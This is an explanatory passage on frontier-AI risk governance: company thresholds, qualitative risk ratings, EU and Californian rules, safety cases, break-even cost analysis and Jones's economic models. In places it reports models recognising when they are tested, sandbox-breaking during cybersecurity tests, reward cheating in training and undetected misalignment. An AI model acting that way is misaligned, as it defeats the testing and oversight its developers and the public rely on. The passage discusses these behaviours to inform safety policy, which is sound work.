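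Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, since a company learns what its tests can measure. But a company about to cross a threshold has an obvious reason to change it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without giving a clear reason, and outsiders can't easily tell this from honest revision. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too.

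### Ratings in words

Anthropic also rates some risks in words. In the September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

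Uncertainty alone can reasonably raise the rating, even if the models have not become more dangerous. Similarly, the chance of an error in a safety report can outweigh the small risk calculated in it.

But the words don't show how large the change was. A reader who takes "very low" to mean one in a million and "low" to mean one in 1,000 will think the risk rose a thousandfold, while another might think it doubled. Readers also can't compare the rating directly with Hubinger's 10%, because Anthropic was rating its existing models, not a future superintelligence.

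The August report supports the rating with a chain of claims, most of them also expressed in words rather than numbers. One claim is that severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

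Whether these lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If each line cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent lines would cut them by a factor of 81. If all four relied on the models behaving in tests as they normally do, they might together cut the odds by a factor of little more than three. The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested.

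Outsiders can at least check a written chain of claims. The testing organisation METR, for example, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Such agreement is a weak form of reproducibility, because two assessors who both write "low" could have very different probabilities in mind.

### What Europe and California require

The European Union asks companies to estimate a probability but doesn't insist on a number. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by signing the July 2025 Code of Practice. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but the estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The code's examples include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, and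 a score of "moderate".

Every signatory to the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers that refer to what the model can do, and it may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached, and it may give this forecast as a probability distribution.

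A signatory to the code may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. It chooses its own criteria, but has to explain and justify them. If two AI companies chose different limits, each could follow its own rules and accept a risk that the other would refuse. In British industry, by contrast, the regulator decides how much risk is tolerable.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. As Stelling and colleagues note, the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A breach would be much harder to prove if a company had promised to "consider" a pause than if it had promised to pause in defined circumstances, so the law may encourage vague commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the European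 and Californian rules, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation.

### The case for a limit in numbers

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit risk directly. In one of their examples of a risk threshold, an AI system must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, but harder to apply, because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

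An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator says that AI may cause at most one attack with 1,000 deaths every 1,000 years. Analysts think 100 groups a year would attempt such an attack. Each attempt may then succeed with a probability of at most

0.001 / 100 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Experts next judge how much help a group would need from AI to reach that success rate. The company looks for a test that detects this level of help and sets its capability threshold somewhat below it. From then on, engineers only have to run the test.

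The result could still be badly wrong, since the number of groups might be ten or 1,000. But if a critic argues that it is 1,000, the regulator can see that this would require a stricter threshold. It is much harder for critics to challenge a company that simply declares an ability "too dangerous".

*Risk Tiers* (2025), by Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, goes further and presents tiers based on numerical likelihood and severity as a gold standard to work towards for AI. With such tiers, a regulator could treat a one-in-100 chance of ten deaths differently from a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, even if a test of ability detected the same skill behind both. But the top tiers would contain the most capable systems, for which SaferAI's estimates were least reliable.

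Current company policies fall far short of either proposal. All 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Across all 65 criteria, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%.

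These scores should be read with some caution. The assessors work for SaferAI and marked the companies against a risk management framework that some of them had helped write, so a low score partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's approach. They also judged the companies' written promises, and a company may do better or worse than it promised. Still, their main argument for explicit limits is sound, because a company that chooses its safeguards without stating a limit has still accepted some level of risk, and outsiders can't see what it is.

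A numerical limit can also give a false impression of rigour. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which described a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. She objected that companies hadn't rigorously justified their numerical thresholds. Concorde's thresholds weren't rigorously justified either, but an AI limit would have to be useful long before it had a service record behind it.

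### Marginal risk

A company can also ask how much danger its model adds to existing risks, which is called the marginal risk. If terrorists have a 1% chance a year of making a biological weapon with existing tools, and a 1.1% chance after a new model comes out, the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points a year. This is a sensible question for a company deciding whether to withhold a model, because withholding answers that a search engine already gives doesn't protect anyone.

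Comparing each new model with what is already there lets risk accumulate, because the baseline includes the previous models. Suppose every company follows a rule that no release may raise the existing risk by more than a tenth. If each release reaches that limit, a 1% risk grows to 2.6% after ten releases and nearly 11% after 25. Measuring each release against a fixed starting point, such as the risk in 2023, would prevent this, but analysts would have to estimate the risk under conditions that no longer exist.

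Rival companies make the problem worse. If five companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that holding back its own would change almost nothing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included announcing the change publicly and ensuring that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could slip across the industry if companies measure their risk against one another's.

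Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints reproduced by Mowshowitz, says the third version abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. The usual defence is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. That may be right, but every company can use the same defence.

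A common rule would remove the excuse. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to block a model's training as well as its release if they considered the risk unacceptable (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before continuing, but it did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Both proposals would make competitors follow the same rule, but someone would still have to decide what "unacceptable" and "adequate" mean.

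### Safety cases

A regulator can require the developer to make that argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with "does not pose unacceptable risk", so a safety case needs a limit on risk, though not necessarily a numerical one. Stelling and colleagues summarise the three arguments developers mostly use, which are that the system can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument will stop working as AI becomes more capable, and the other two depend on evidence that is much harder to get.

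On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities keep emerging.

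Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should search training tasks for ways a model could earn rewards by cheating, and track how often it recognises that it is being tested. They should also keep records of its actions that nobody can alter (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Several senior leaders should review each safety case, and any one should be able to veto the training run. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)).

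None of this requires a probability. A leader can veto a run because the sandbox has a hole, without any view on the chance of extinction. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz proposes giving vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced AI safe, partly because they rely on listing the dangers.

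Safety engineers had already criticised the way AI researchers use the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), says that researchers have adopted the name but left out most of the method. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965. In industries like this one, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write about a document that a developer produces at the end, to show that tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and passing its flight tests is only part of the evidence.

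Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case could become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made. In one published example for AI, test evidence is placed directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. A failed attack in a test supports that claim only if real attackers have neither better tools nor more time than the testers, and a proper safety case would have to argue that this is true.

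OpenAI's proposal addresses part of the criticism by requiring the argument before training continues, when engineers can still change the design. But it covers only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages. A flaw from an earlier stage of training might become dangerous only after a company gives the model new tools.

### Break-even analysis

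A safety case still leaves a government to decide how much it should spend, or make others spend, on reducing the risk. For this it needs less than the probability of catastrophe. It only needs to know whether the probability is above the level at which a precaution pays for itself. Write p for the probability, C for the cost of the precaution, L for the loss in a catastrophe and r for the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The expected benefit is p × L × r, so the precaution is worth its cost if

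p > C / (L × r).

Suppose a package of safety rules would cost the world $1 trillion over ten years and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction in that time. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. The break-even probability is

1 / (8,000 × 0.1) = 0.00125,

or 0.125%.

Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects the rules to bring a benefit of $8 trillion. The expected benefit is $80 trillion at 10% and $400 trillion at 50%. People with these three estimates disagree by up to a factor of 50, but they should all support the rules. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% expects a benefit of only $80 billion and should oppose them.

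Most published estimates of existential catastrophe are above the break-even point of 0.125%, though many of them cover a much longer period than ten years. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is above it, while the 0.12% from the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration is almost equal to it. For a precaution like this one, much of the argument about whether the risk is 2% or 20% makes no difference to the decision.

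The conclusion depends on the inputs, however, and all of those in the example are invented. The table changes them.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125% |
| Each life is worth $10 million | 0.0125% |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 1.25% |
| The rules cost $10 trillion | 1.25% |
| The rules remove only 1% of the risk | 1.25% |
| The rules cost $10 trillion and remove only 1% of the risk | 12.5% |
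| One country pays the $1 trillion and counts only its own 340 million people, at $10 million each | 0.29% |

In the second-to-last row, people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 50% should make different choices, so their disagreement matters again. The calculation can include lives lost because of the rules, as well as money. If the rules also delayed medicines that would have saved 10 million people, the total cost in the original example would rise to $11 trillion and the break-even probability to about 1.4%.

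The weakest input is r, the share of the risk that the rules remove. Nobody has measured it, and people who disagree about the danger will often disagree about r too. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would be uncontrollable may expect ordinary safety rules to achieve nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase the risk. If they are right about a particular rule, r is negative and no probability of catastrophe could justify that rule. Break-even analysis therefore shifts much of the argument from how likely a catastrophe is to how much a precaution would help. Testers can study the second question, at least partly, for some safeguards.

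### Jones's models

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, examines how much risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. Jones imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes and then stop. While it uses AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. He assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption.

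If one more year of AI brings 10% more consumption at a 1% risk of losing everything, the risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so at some point they should stop taking the risk.

How long the society should use AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In one version, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. The society should then use AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry about a one in three chance of extinction over the whole period. In another version, extra wealth loses its value faster, and no amount of it could raise well-being by more than a sixth. In that case, the society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk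 of about 4%.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, even the society that always values more wealth should not start using AI, because each year of AI would bring only five units of extra consumption for every unit of risk, less than the six that life is already worth. These results are too sensitive to justify a particular limit, but they show that two people with the same estimate of the risk could reasonably make opposite choices because they value wealth differently.

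Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than wealth does. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also greatly reduces deaths from disease, because they are then exchanging one risk of death for another. Take someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year and values each future year 1% less than the one before. Halving the yearly chance of death makes the rest of this person's life a third more valuable, so they should accept up to a 25% risk of dying immediately in exchange. Counting future generations would again make the acceptable risk much smaller.

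In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value preventing one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of national income a year. Jones adds that in 2020 the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its income to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

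His full model allows for spending that doesn't work well. Under most combinations of assumptions he tries, the country should spend at least 1% of its income each year on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year. But if the risk is small enough, or money does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero. How well prevention works matters as much as the probability, as it does in break-even analysis.

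### Small probabilities and huge stakes

These calculations don't justify unlimited spending if they count only people now alive. In the example above, even the deaths of all 8 billion people didn't justify spending $1 trillion at a probability of 0.01%. But if future generations count, there is a serious worry that anyone could justify anything by imagining a large enough disaster. If extinction would also prevent 10 million billion future lives, each worth $1 million, the break-even probability falls to one in a billion. Almost nobody could claim to be sure that the risk is lower than that.

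A government has to compare a precaution against an AI catastrophe with other uses of the money as well as with doing nothing. If future lives count, they count equally when a plague or a nuclear war might cause extinction, so the stakes are enormous on both sides of the comparison. The money should go where it reduces the total risk most, which still depends on the probabilities and on how well each precaution works.

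Using a tiny chance of preventing extinction to justify a new rule also requires evidence that the rule is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. Someone can suggest that the rule has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, but it might have the same chance of causing it, perhaps by handing the lead to a reckless developer. Without a reason to think either outcome is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out, however large the stakes. Astronomers can give such a reason for tracking asteroids, because an early warning would help.

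Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours and doesn't worry about it. This rule would keep a government from acting on the wildest speculation, but it would also let people divide a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore. If 1,000 AI projects each had a one-in-20,000 chance of causing human extinction, each would fall below Buffon's threshold, but together they would have about a 5% chance of causing it.
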